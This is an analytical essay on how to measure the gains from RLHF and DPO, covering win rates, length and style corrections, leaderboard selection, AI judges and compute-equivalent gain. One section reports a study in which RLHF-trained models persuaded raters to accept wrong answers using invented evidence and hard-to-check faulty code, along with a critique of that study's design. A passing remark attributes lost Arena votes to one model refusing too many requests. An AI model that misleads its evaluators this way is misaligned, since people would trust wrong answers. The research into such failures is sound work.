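In the InstructGPT chart, plain GPT-3 does worst, GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt does better, SFT does better still, and RLHF does best. Ouyang and colleagues also mixed pre-training text into the RLHF stage to protect benchmark scores, and this made little difference to raters' preferences.

The ranking of the models is clearer than the size of the gaps between them. In the table above, InstructGPT leads the SFT model by slightly more than it leads few-shot GPT-3. That would rank few-shot GPT-3 above SFT, contrary to the chart, but the intervals overlap, so this could be chance. The best single estimate of what RLHF added is InstructGPT's 73.4% win rate over SFT, an Elo lead of 176 points. This is far smaller than its 85% win rate over plain GPT-3, a lead of 301 points. Like the sentiment scores, even this estimate doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF,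 because RLHF did not start from this SFT model.

More recent comparisons give widely varying results for this last step. In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, Sencar, Beka and colleagues (2026) used expert raters and followed most of the procedure above. They wanted a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model to answer in line with principles drawn from Islamic ethics, theology and law. Seven experts spent about a year producing some 2,800 example answers and 5,400 preference pairs. The team then trained three versions of the model: one without the new data, one with only the example answers, and one with both the answers and the preference pairs.

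Three senior scholars, who had also led the work on the data, judged answers to 150 new prompts. They did not know which model had written which answer, and the order was random. They could choose either answer, declare a tie between two good answers, or say that both had failed.

The new examples made a large difference. The scholars preferred the model trained on them in 51.3% of judgements and the original in 14.4%. Adding the preference pairs made a much smaller difference. The scholars preferred the model trained on both kinds of data in 28.0% of judgements and the one trained only on examples in 20.9%. Excluding ties and cases where both models failed, the win rates are 78% and 57%, or leads of about 221 and 51 Elo points.

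Whether the smaller lead is real depends partly on how the judgements are counted. The 28.0% and 20.9% correspond to 126 and 94 judgements. Treating these as independent would give a one-sided p-value of about .02, meaning that a lead this large would arise by chance about one time in 50 if the models were equally good. But three scholars judged each pair of answers, so Sencar and colleagues took the majority verdict on each prompt and got a p-value of .166. Their test is safer, but it loses information by leaving out prompts on which all three scholars disagreed. There were probably many of these, since agreement on this comparison was only 0.036 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

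The experiment also tests only the *extra* preference pairs. All three models went through DPO on a general set of about 190,000 pairs, so the result doesn't show what preference optimization as a whole added. The 5,400 extra pairs may be too few to have much effect among so many others, although 2,800 examples did have a large effect among 2.9 million.

A comparison in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) comes closer to isolating the whole step. It starts from chat versions of Qwen and Gemma and compares further SFT with the same SFT followed by DPO, using HH-RLHF data from the preference collection that Bai and colleagues built. Excluding ties, Qwen beat its original chat model in 79.0% of comparisons after SFT and 82.0% after SFT and DPO. For Gemma, the win rates were 50.1% and 54.2%. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, DPO added about 30 Elo points in each case, enough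 to win roughly 54% or 55% of direct comparisons with the SFT model. The gain is small, and the SFT scores lie within the 95% intervals for the DPO scores.

Applying DPO to the chat models without the extra SFT produced win rates of about 47%. The preference data seems to have helped only after SFT on the same kind of conversation.

The gain from preference optimization evidently depends a great deal on the model and the data. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) compares preference-optimized models with their SFT baselines, using GPT-4 as the judge. Models trained with DPO on human-labelled pairs won 43.9% of comparisons on HH-RLHF in one set of results and 75.9% in another. On two other datasets, their win rates ranged from 55.7% to 80.8%. Some of these rates are higher than InstructGPT's 73.4% and others are much lower, so an analyst can't apply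 that figure to later models.

None of these win rates separates the effect of the preference judgements from that of extra training. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, reports a version of the control from the previous section. Further SFT on the preferred answers alone lowered the SFT model's score on every test, whereas DPO on the same data improved the model. In that recipe, at least, the benefit came from the contrast between better and worse answers, not from imitating the better ones.

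### Why "preferred to a larger model" does not mean "as capable"

Before InstructGPT, another small model had already beaten a much larger one in this kind of test. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained models to summarize Reddit posts and asked raters to compare the results with summaries by the posts' authors. Raters preferred the summaries of a 1.3B model trained on human feedback 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. Longer summaries account for some of the advantage, as the next section explains.

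The supervised models in that experiment were good baselines in one respect, because the feedback models started from them. But Stiennon and colleagues could not afford to collect an equivalent amount of high-quality example summaries, so they could not say how much of the gap more SFT would have closed. They also found that as training pushed the reward higher, raters' opinions of the summaries improved at first and then fell, so a rising reward score is no substitute for human ratings.

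Bai and colleagues extended the comparison to open-ended conversation, with models from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Crowdworkers talked to two models at once and chose the better answer at every turn. The baseline was a 52B model trained to behave as if its prompt always included examples of good conversations, which makes the comparison fairer than using a base model. Crowdworkers judged that the RLHF models improved significantly with weekly training on fresh feedback.

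The same crowdworkers preferred the best RLHF model to professional writers about 57% of the time. Bai and colleagues warned that this might not hold for real-world tasks, and few people would take the result to mean that a 2022 language model could do a professional writer's job. The claim that a 1.3B model matches a 175B one should be read with the same caution.

A small model can win most comparisons with a larger one even if the larger model's answers are better when it attempts the task. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the small model follows the instruction on 90% of prompts and the large one on 40%, and that their failures are independent. Raters always prefer an answer that follows the instruction over one that doesn't. When both follow it, raters prefer the large model's answer 70% of the time, and when neither does, they choose at random. The small model then wins 68% of comparisons: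 54% in which only it follows the instruction, 11% in which both do, and 3% in which neither does. A better prompt could reverse this result without changing either model. If it gets the large model to follow the instruction 95% of the time, the small model wins only 30% of comparisons.

The real result is stronger than this example, because the 1.3B InstructGPT beat GPT-3 even when GPT-3 had a few-shot prompt. Instruction-following in the narrow sense is therefore probably not the whole explanation. But the prompt took only a few hours to find, and it could not give GPT-3 all the information about the contractors' preferences that InstructGPT got from their rankings.

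InstructGPT was trained to do better on human preference, which the raters then scored, and GPT-3 was not. The contractors who judged InstructGPT's answers had also supplied the rankings used to train it, and the training and evaluation prompts came from the same service. The second group of raters rules out the possibility that InstructGPT had learned only the quirks of particular people. It doesn't rule out an advantage from training for the criteria themselves, because new raters who want the same things will also favour the model trained to provide them.

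Contractors put helpfulness first when they labelled the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. This change in criteria makes the test a little more independent of the training, but both sets of instructions describe a good assistant, and neither includes a measure of how hard a problem the model can solve.

The larger models' advantage also reappears when both sizes get the same training. In the summarization experiment, raters clearly preferred the 6.7B feedback model to the 1.3B one. The extra parameters should have made little difference if feedback had given the small model what size gives a large one. This result and InstructGPT's HellaSwag scores suggest that training on preferences and adding parameters improve partly different things. A preference test on everyday requests gives much more weight to what preference training improves.

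## Correcting preference scores for length, style and persuasive errors

A preference score can rise even if the answers don't improve. Raters tend to favour answers that are long, neatly formatted and confident, and answers that agree with them. The reward model learns these tastes along with everything else raters want, and the language model then learns to satisfy them.

Even a mild preference among raters can have a large effect on the trained model. Suppose two answers are equally good, but raters pick the longer one 60% of the time. On the Bradley-Terry scale, that is a reward difference of $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. With $\beta$ at 0.02, as in InstructGPT, fully optimizing the RLHF objective would multiply the odds of the longer answer by $e^{0.41/0.02}$, which is more than 600 million. Real training stops far short of that, but it could still produce a model that nearly always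 writes long answers. Such a model would win close to 60% of comparisons with a predecessor that wrote short answers, even if the content had not improved.

### How much of the gain is length

Stiennon and colleagues noticed that their summarization models wrote longer summaries after training on feedback, so part of those models' win rates may come from length alone. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, tried to measure this effect. They applied RLHF to 7-billion-parameter Llama models using three sets of preference data. WebGPT contains human judgements of long answers to general questions, Stack uses upvotes on technical questions from Stack Exchange, and RLCD contains conversations with preferences that a language model generated.

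They sorted the answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward before and after RLHF within each bin. A gain within a bin can't come from a shift to much longer answers. They also ran RLHF with a formula in place of the reward model. The formula, $1 - |\text{length}/L - 1|$, depends only on the answer's length and is highest at the target length $L$. AI judges then compared the models trained with each reward against the SFT model.

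| Preference data | Average length before and after RLHF | Share of reward gain within length bins | Win rate over SFT, normal RLHF | Win rate over SFT, length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 to 230 tokens | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 to 257 tokens | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 to 94 tokens | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The 2% for WebGPT is shaky because few answers from before and after training fell into the same bins. In a run with a stronger penalty for moving away from the SFT model, the share was 15%. The figure for Stack is higher partly because its SFT answers had little room to grow before reaching the length limit.

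Length alone can't explain the results in the last two columns. On WebGPT, the model trained on the length formula averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of the time. When Singhal and colleagues took the longest of eight SFT answers, the average rose to 141 tokens but the win rate was only 48%. They suspect that training on the formula also made answers more descriptive, because the penalty ruled out padding and repetition as ways to get longer. Still, the reward models had learned from thousands of comparisons and did no better than a formula that ignores whether an answer is right. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the WebGPT data so that longer answers didn't win more often, the reward model's accuracy at predicting preferences fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to chance.

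### Estimating the win rate at equal length

A regression can estimate what a win rate would have been if both models had written answers of the same length. The best-known example is Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*. AlpacaEval gives 805 instructions to the model under test and to a fixed baseline, and a GPT-4 Turbo judge compares the answers. Dubois and colleagues fitted this formula to the judge's choices:

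$$P(\text{model wins}) = \sigma\!\left(\theta_m-\theta_b \;+\; \phi\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{\ell_m-\ell_b}{s}\right) +\; (\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)$$

The first term, $\theta_m-\theta_b$, is the general difference in strength between the model and the baseline. In the second, $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$ are the lengths of the two answers, $s$ is the standard deviation of the difference in length, and $\phi$ is the weight on length. The tanh function flattens, so each extra paragraph counts for less than the one before. The third term accounts for the difficulty of each instruction, $\gamma_x$, which may affect the two models differently. To get the length-controlled win rate, the analyst sets the second term to zero and averages over the instructions.

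Suppose a hypothetical model has $\theta_m-\theta_b = -0.2$ and $\phi = 0.8$, ignoring the third term. When its answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the length term is $0.8\tanh(1)$, or 0.61, and the model wins $\sigma(0.41)$ = 60% of the time. Correcting to equal length removes this term and lowers the win rate to $\sigma(-0.2)$ = 45%, so the model now loses to the baseline more often than it wins.

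Dubois and colleagues tested the correction by asking GPT-4 Turbo, which was also the baseline, to be concise or detailed:

| Instruction to GPT-4 Turbo | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 22.9% | 41.9% |
| None | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Give as much detail as possible | 64.3% | 51.6% |

The correction also changed the order of the leaderboard. A Mistral model trained with DPO and using best-of-16 sampling had a raw win rate of 34.9%, more than twice the 15.8% of the June 2023 version of GPT-4, but its answers were also more than twice as long. With length controlled, the two models were nearly tied, at 30.0% and 30.2%. Open models trained with RLHF lost the most places, as one would expect if preference optimization had taught them to write longer answers.

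The correction raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a large public vote, from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. This is weaker support for the correction than it looks, because Chatbot Arena's voters also favour long answers.

### Style control in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, since renamed LMArena and then Arena, lets anyone type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Its organisers turn the votes into ratings with a Bradley-Terry regression. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes adding four style features to this regression: length in tokens, and the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. Each feature is the difference between the two answers' values divided by their sum, then normalized. Before normalization, a 20-token difference in length gives 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20.

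Length had a coefficient of 0.249, so an answer one unit longer on the normalized scale gains about 43 Elo points, enough to win 56% of comparisons with an equally good answer. The other three features were worth only 3 to 5 points each.

The ranking changed much more than these numbers might suggest. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini had shared sixth place, and the correction moved them to fourth, eleventh and eighteenth. Lambert had looked through GPT-4o mini's contests with Claude 3.5 Sonnet for his newsletter, Interconnects. *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* attributes the smaller model's success to its use of lists and line breaks, and to Claude refusing too many requests. Style control can adjust for the lists, but its four features do not include refusals.

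There is no fixed list of features to control for. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* describes a later version of the correction that also controls for emoji and for how positive an answer sounds.

### What a correction can wrongly remove

Answers are sometimes longer because they are better. If preference optimization teaches a model to show its working or include a missing ingredient list, raters have good reason to prefer the result, but the regression will attribute part of that improvement to length. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where explaining the steps may make an answer both better and longer. The same could be true of tone, since cheerful answers may also tend to be good ones.

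The corrected figure is also less reliable when one model nearly always writes more than the other. Few pairs have similar lengths, so the estimate depends on the shape of the fitted curve. A developer could exploit this. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except where they were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The altered answers had a raw win rate of 3.7%, but a simple version of the correction raised it to 25.9% because it attributed the losses to the answers' short length. A safeguard in the published version reduced this to 12.2%.

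Telling raters to follow a strict list of criteria also leaves out part of what people prefer. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied 317 million real-world judgements, such as votes, prizes and editors' decisions. It compared models that predicted these judgements from written criteria with models that learned from the texts directly. In humour, fiction and peer review, the written criteria captured only 61% to 85% of the preference that people shared. Models that gave more weight to the criteria lost more of the rest.

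An analyst should report the win rate both with and without the length correction, because the corrected figure is closer to the truth if length has no value in itself, while the raw figure is closer if all the extra length is useful. A better test gives both models the same word limit and compares them again, though this measures performance under a limit that ordinary users may not set.

### Errors that raters miss

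Length and style controls don't help when raters mistake a wrong answer for a right one. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) found that overall preference scores give too little weight to factual errors and inconsistency. When the study varied how assertively models wrote, people preferred the more assertive answers, and assertiveness distorted their judgement of which answers contained errors. Preliminary evidence in the paper suggested that RLHF makes models more assertive.

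Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked whether RLHF makes errors harder to spot. They used two tasks with known answers:

- In the reading task, QuALITY, the model read a passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people recruited online, many of them teachers, writers and editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, roughly a quarter of an hour's reading.
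- In the programming task, APPS, the model wrote a program to solve a problem. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct, and could run it on tests they wrote themselves.

Wen and colleagues trained two models for the reading task, one using a reward model built on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other using a general reward model built on Chatbot Arena votes. Raters judged answers to 250 questions per task from the models before and after training, without knowing which was which.

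| Training | Rise in approval | Rater error, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The share of correct answers hardly changed in any of the three runs. In the first, raters ended up doing worse than chance. The trained models argued more consistently for wrong answers and backed them with more convincing invented evidence, including statistics. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test a rater wrote. The reward for programming was whether a program passed two easy tests, so that result is not strictly about preference optimization. Wen and colleagues chose this reward to imitate how their raters checked code.

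Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the experiment's code and found that training on the reading task had cut each story off after a few hundred tokens. In about 87% of cases, according to GPT-4o, the remaining text did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model was not given the story at all. The language model therefore could not learn to answer correctly, and the reward model could not check its answers, so training could only reward answers for sounding persuasive.

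Chandna and colleagues then reran the training with the general reward model, this time supplying the full story, switching to the newer Llama 3.1 and letting the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, but it stayed close to chance when they kept the other changes and removed the story text. They reran only this setting and did not repeat the human ratings. Since 49% is about chance on a two-option question, much of the rise may come from the model learning to use a story it could already understand.

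Wen and colleagues defend their design in a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a version of the same critique. They say that popular training software commonly cuts off text, and that they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people with no time to check a long source. That may describe some training runs, but the original paper presented its set-up as standard RLHF and did not mention either limitation. The ratings are still valid, and people who had the passage in front of them accepted far more wrong answers from the trained models. The experiment is good evidence that approval and correctness can diverge, but we can't infer much from it about how far they diverge in a well-built training run.

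The arithmetic shows why the raters' error rate matters so much. If a model is correct with probability $c$, and raters approve a share $t$ of its right answers and $f$ of its wrong ones, its approval rate is:

$$A = c\,t + (1-c)\,f$$

Suppose a model is right half the time, and raters approve 70% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Its approval rate is 55%. If training raises $f$, the share of wrong answers that raters approve, to 65% and changes nothing else, the approval rate rises to 67.5%. An analyst who used the raters' old error rates to estimate the model's accuracy would get $(0.675-0.40)/(0.70-0.40)$, or 92%, though the model is still right only half the time. Rater error rates measured before training therefore can't be relied on to correct scores obtained after it.

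### Models that imitate a better one

Raters can also miss a large gap in ability between two models that write similarly. Developers have fine-tuned weaker open models on answers from ChatGPT and similar systems. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) found that this improved the weaker models' style and ability to follow instructions, but did little for factual accuracy, coding or problem solving. Crowd workers' ratings largely failed to show the remaining gap between these models and the ones they imitated.

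This was SFT with no preference optimization, so it isn't direct evidence about RLHF, but it does show that a model can win over raters by learning a style of writing. The result doesn't hold for all imitation, since DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which imitated a much stronger model, kept its lead in Wang and Heckel's tests.

### Public leaderboards

A leaderboard adds another source of error, because developers can choose which model to enter. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined records of about 2 million Chatbot Arena contests and counted 27 unreleased variants that Meta tested there shortly before it launched Llama 4. Developers did not have to publish the scores of variants they dropped. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and the organisers have an interest in defending it.

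Picking the highest-scoring of many variants inflates the reported score even if all are equally good. To show this, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names, and it scored 1052 and 1069. Arena replied that the error margins of about 20 points each way overlap, so the scores do not really differ. Both sides are right, because a margin of 20 points implies a standard error of about 10, and with that much error the highest-scoring of 27 equally good variants would be rated about 20 points too high on average by luck.

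That advantage fades as new votes come in after release. Arena puts it at about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes. Singh and colleagues report much larger gains from simulations, but their figures are inconsistent, with about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 from 20 in another. Arena objects that the researchers chose the spread between variants on which these numbers depend, and says that any developer may test as many variants as capacity allows. For developers who test more than 10 variants at once, it promised to mark scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in.

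A more lasting problem is that developers can train for the leaderboard. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a 7B model three times with the same amount of data but different shares of Chatbot Arena conversations. They tested each version on ArenaHard, which has 500 difficult Chatbot Arena prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as the opponent.

| Share of Arena data in training | ArenaHard win rate | MMLU score |
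|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while the MMLU score fell slightly. Someone who saw only the win rates could easily conclude that the third model was far more capable than the first. The gain may still have value, because people do send prompts like these and multiple-choice questions can't measure how well a model answers them. Arena points out that no human voted in this test, so it doesn't show that a model would gain as much on the real leaderboard.

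### AI judges

Many of the win rates in this literature come from AI judges, which are cheap enough to use throughout development. Their preferences on length and style resemble people's, and developers can exploit them more easily because the same judge scores every answer. AI judges may also favour their own writing. Dubois and colleagues had three models judge the same leaderboard. Mistral Large's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo was 32.7% with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge and 45.5% with Mistral Large itself as the judge. Some of that difference was general leniency, since judging by Mistral Large also raised GPT-3.5's win rate from 19.3% to 28.9%. The three judges ranked the models in the same order, so the choice of judge mainly affected the size of the gaps. But judges can agree without measuring quality. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2025) reports that AI judges' preferences did not correlate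 with more concrete measures of how well preference optimization had worked.

### Checks that make a preference figure usable

1. Include questions with known answers. For the models before and after training, report how often each is correct, how often raters approve, and how many wrong answers raters accept.
2. Use raters who know the subject, and let them open sources or run code. Give a random part of the sample much more time. If the win rate drops when raters have longer to check, some of the original lead came from errors they had missed.
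3. Publish the average length of each model's answers, and the win rate with and without controls for length and style. If the two models' answers rarely overlap in length, repeat the comparison with a common word limit.
4. Choose the final checkpoint on one set of prompts and measure its win rate on another, with fresh votes. Say how many variants took part in the selection.
5. Compare any AI judge with expert raters on a sample of the same pairs. Avoid a judge from the same family as either model, or one that supplied the preferences used in training.

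## Converting the gain into equivalent training compute

Even a carefully corrected win rate doesn't show how the gain from preference optimization compares with the gain from building a bigger model or pre-training it on more text. Forecasters want to know how much of that scaling preference optimization replaces. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) introduced a unit for this, the compute-equivalent gain (CEG), which is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match the improvement without the technique.

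Their calculation has four steps:

1. Train a model with compute $C$ and without the technique, and measure its performance, $p$. The run should be efficient, so that no smaller run could reach $p$.
2. Train a model with the same compute, apply the technique, and measure its performance, $p^*$.
3. Estimate $C'$, the compute that a model without the technique would need to reach $p^*$.
4. Divide to get the CEG, $C'/C$.

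Researchers count training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual additions and multiplications that a computer performs. Suppose three base models from one family score 30%, 40% and 50% on an exam after $10^{21}$, $10^{22}$ and $10^{23}$ FLOP of pre-training. Each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points, so the scores lie on a straight line against the logarithm of compute. Post-training then raises the middle model from 40% to 46%. On the line, a base model reaches 46% at $10^{22.6}$ FLOP, or about $4\times10^{22}$, so the CEG is 4. If $b$ is the number of points that a tenfold increase in compute adds, the general formula is:

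$$\text{CEG} = \frac{C'}{C} = 10^{(p^*-p)/b}$$

To isolate the effect of preference optimization, the line has to be fitted to the scores of SFT models of different sizes, and $p$ has to be the SFT checkpoint's score.

The gain is in the exponent, so a small error in it becomes a large error in the CEG. If the 6-point gain could be off by 3 points either way, the CEG could be anywhere from 2 to 8. The slope matters even more. If a tenfold increase in compute added only 2 points, the same 6-point gain would give a CEG of 1,000, and the same 3-point error would put it anywhere from 32 to 32,000.

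The CEG can also be defined as the factor by which a developer could *cut* compute and still get the original score. The two definitions agree only if the technique adds the same number of points at every scale. Suppose that in the example it helps larger models more, so that post-trained models gain 12 points with each tenfold increase in compute instead of 10. A post-trained model then reaches the original 40% at about $3.2\times10^{21}$ FLOP, so the CEG is 3.2 by the second definition but still 4 by the first.

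Davidson and colleagues used results from other papers instead of running their own experiments. They looked for small models that used a technique and outperformed larger models that didn't. If the larger model took 20 times as much compute to train, the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) is at least 20. Where a paper tested enough model sizes, they could fit a curve instead. Lower bounds need fewer assumptions than a fitted curve, but a bound from a single comparison can't exceed the ratio of training compute between the largest and smallest models in the paper.

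### The estimate of 3,900 for InstructGPT

For InstructGPT, Davidson and colleagues started from the chart of raters' preferences discussed earlier. OpenAI trained every GPT-3 model on 300 billion tokens, so compute is proportional to the number of parameters. The 175B model took about 30 times as much compute as the 6B model and about 130 times as much as the 1.3B model. From the chart, they concluded:

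- A few-shot prompt helped GPT-3 more than a 130-fold increase in size.
- SFT improved on the prompt by more than a further 30-fold increase would have.
- RLHF improved on SFT by more than a further 130-fold increase would have.

They multiplied the last two factors to get a CEG of more than 3,900 for SFT and RLHF together. They estimated a CEG above 130 on three public benchmarks but found no gain on many others. They estimated that all this post-training used about 0.3% as much compute as GPT-3's pre-training.

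The 3,900 is poorly supported, so these figures are weak evidence that preference optimization yields a very large gain for the compute it uses. Even the arithmetic is uncertain, because a footnote in the same paper gives the calculation as 4 × 130 = 520, and the paper doesn't reconcile the two results.

Multiplying the factors also extends the estimate beyond any model in the experiment. By the method of lower bounds, the factor of 130 means that a 1.3B model with RLHF did better than a 175B model with SFT alone. The factor of 30 means that a 6B model with SFT did better than a 175B model with only a prompt. Combining these results requires assuming that SFT is still worth a factor of 30 when the SFT model has 175 billion parameters. The 1.3B InstructGPT would then match a prompted GPT-3 with about 5 trillion parameters, a model that OpenAI never trained and that would have taken about $9\times10^{24}$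 FLOP to train.

Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of about $2\times10^{25}$ FLOP for GPT-4, roughly twice the compute needed to train a 5-trillion-parameter GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens. Few people would expect raters to prefer a 1.3B InstructGPT to the base version of GPT-4 with a good prompt. This comparison isn't a fair refutation, because GPT-4's developers probably used their compute much better than the larger GPT-3 would have, but it does show that "3,900 times the compute" would mean little outside the GPT-3 family.

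Ouyang and colleagues found that the 1.3B InstructGPT beat few-shot GPT-3. Without any multiplication, this result directly supports a smaller claim, that the CEG of SFT and RLHF together is above about 135 on this measure.

Even the figure of 135 depends on the choice of measure. Davidson and colleagues themselves call the preference result "overly optimistic", because reinforcement learning optimized the model for this kind of rating.

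### How a flat scaling curve inflates the gain

A high CEG can mean that the technique helps a lot, or that extra pre-training helps very little. For example, raters' judgements put InstructGPT about 176 Elo points ahead of the SFT model. That same lead would give a CEG of about 8 if tenfold more pre-training were worth 200 Elo points to an SFT model, 58 if it were worth 100 points, and 3,300 if it were worth 50.

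The few-shot prompt suggests that the real curve for GPT-3 was shallow. On Davidson and colleagues' reading of the chart, the prompt was worth more than a 130-fold increase in size, although it took only a few hours to find. It is more likely that size alone did little to make GPT-3 answer requests the way raters wanted than that the prompt was extraordinarily good.

On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, GPT-3's scores seem to have fallen as the model got larger. Davidson and colleagues put the CEG above 130 on this benchmark and two others, because the 1.3B InstructGPT outscored the 175B GPT-3. But Ouyang and colleagues report that the 1.3B InstructGPT did slightly worse than the 1.3B GPT-3. If both statements refer to the same scores, the 1.3B GPT-3 also outscored the 175B GPT-3, and the lower-bound method would give the smaller model a CEG above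 130 with no post-training.

The larger InstructGPT models made small but significant gains on TruthfulQA, so post-training may well have improved truthfulness at those sizes. The CEG can't measure the improvement because step 3 estimates how much extra pre-training would produce the same score, and extra pre-training seems to have lowered it. The same problem affects the CEG of more than 220 on TruthfulQA that Davidson and colleagues give for WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that can use a web browser.

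TruthfulQA arguably shouldn't have counted toward the estimate. The method excludes benchmarks that measure fairness, alignment or safety, on the grounds that these have less to do with capability, and Ouyang and colleagues list TruthfulQA as a test of safety. The other two benchmarks with a CEG above 130 test summaries of news articles and Reddit posts. A base model can fail at those by continuing the text instead of summarizing it, so a better prompt might also provide part of that gain.

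The CEG is much smaller on HellaSwag, the test of common sense described at the start, because scores on it rise steeply with model size. The 1.3B GPT-3 scored 54.9% and the 175B version 78.1%. If scores between those sizes rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, each tenfold increase in compute adds about 10.9 points. The 1.3B InstructGPT scored 55.2%, a gain of 0.3 points, so its CEG is $10^{0.3/10.9}$, or about 1.07. With about 10,000 questions, each score has a standard error of about half a point, so the gain is indistinguishable from zero. On two reading comprehension tests and on translation, InstructGPT still scored below GPT-3, which means a CEG below 1. The CEG of a single post-training run therefore ranges from less than 1 to more than 135, depending on the test.

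### Other reasons to distrust a single number

The benefit of a technique can change with model size. Chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning before it answers, tends to help larger models more. A compute-equivalent gain measured on a small model may therefore be too low or too high for a large one, and Davidson and colleagues avoid extrapolating their estimates to larger scales. The TruthfulQA results suggest that the benefit of post-training on human feedback also varies with size, since only the smallest model didn't improve.

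Comparison models also need to be trained efficiently, and many weren't. Davidson and colleagues use a rule of thumb that the best number of training tokens is $2\sqrt{C}$, where $C$ is training compute in FLOP. For GPT-3's $3.1\times10^{23}$ FLOP, this gives about 1.1 trillion tokens and a model much smaller than 175 billion parameters. GPT-3 was trained on only 300 billion tokens, so a better-trained model could have matched its scores with less compute. Comparing against GPT-3 therefore overstates how much compute any technique replaces. The 1.3B model was trained on about three times the recommended number of tokens, which biases the estimate downwards, so the two errors partly cancel.

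Davidson and colleagues first calculated the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) from chain-of-thought prompting using results from Google's PaLM models. It was about 9 on several tests and more than 67 on one. When they repeated the calculation with newer models and different tests, the CEG fell to between 1.2 and 2 on seven of the eight. Two differences help to explain the drop. The largest PaLM model had been trained on too little text for its size, and most of the new tests involved less mathematics.

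On the eighth test, a set of algebra problems, chain-of-thought prompting raised the score of the larger of the two models by more than 10 points, but the formula gave an estimate of 0.05, equivalent to a 95% cut in training compute. The estimate is meaningless because, without the prompting, the larger model had scored lower than the smaller one, so the fitted line sloped downwards.

Selection probably also biases published CEGs upward. Researchers tend to report the benchmarks on which their technique does well, and they are more likely to include a larger model for comparison when it makes the technique look good. Davidson and colleagues then usually kept the highest CEG they found for each benchmark. That is reasonable if every estimate is a valid lower bound, but when scores are noisy, it also favors estimates that are high by chance.

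Gains from separate techniques may not multiply either. Davidson and colleagues suspect diminishing returns when several techniques address the same task, but they had too little data to check. Eli and Joel, who extended the analysis for SaferAI's risk-assessment work, also concluded that the existing data was insufficient and that researchers would have to run experiments on how techniques combine. This problem affects the InstructGPT estimate less than most, because that estimate counts what SFT added on top of prompting and what RLHF added on top of SFT. But researchers can't predict how a model with both RLHF and tool use will perform by multiplying CEGs for each from separate papers.

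### InstructGPT beside other techniques

The table compares Davidson and colleagues' estimate for InstructGPT with four others. Toolformer is a 6.7B model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. In verification, a model writes 100 solutions to a maths problem, and a second copy, fine-tuned to spot correct solutions, picks the one to submit.

| Technique | CEG | Training cost as a share of pre-training | Cost of each answer |
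|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompting | Over 26 on SuperGLUE, a set of language tests; about 2 on two other tests | None | 5 to 50 times higher |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | About 9 on several tests; 1.2 to 2 in most of the repeat estimates | None | Up to 10 times higher |
| Toolformer | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates; no significant gain on translation | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Verification | Over 26 on maths word problems | 0.05% | 200 times higher |
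| InstructGPT | Over 3,900 on preferences; over 130 on three benchmarks; none on many others | 0.31% | Unchanged |

Most techniques in the survey have a CEG above 5, and some exceed 20. InstructGPT's CEG of 3,900 is far higher, but it is the only figure in the table based on people's preferences instead of scores on a test with known answers. On tests with known answers, InstructGPT's gains range from very large to none.

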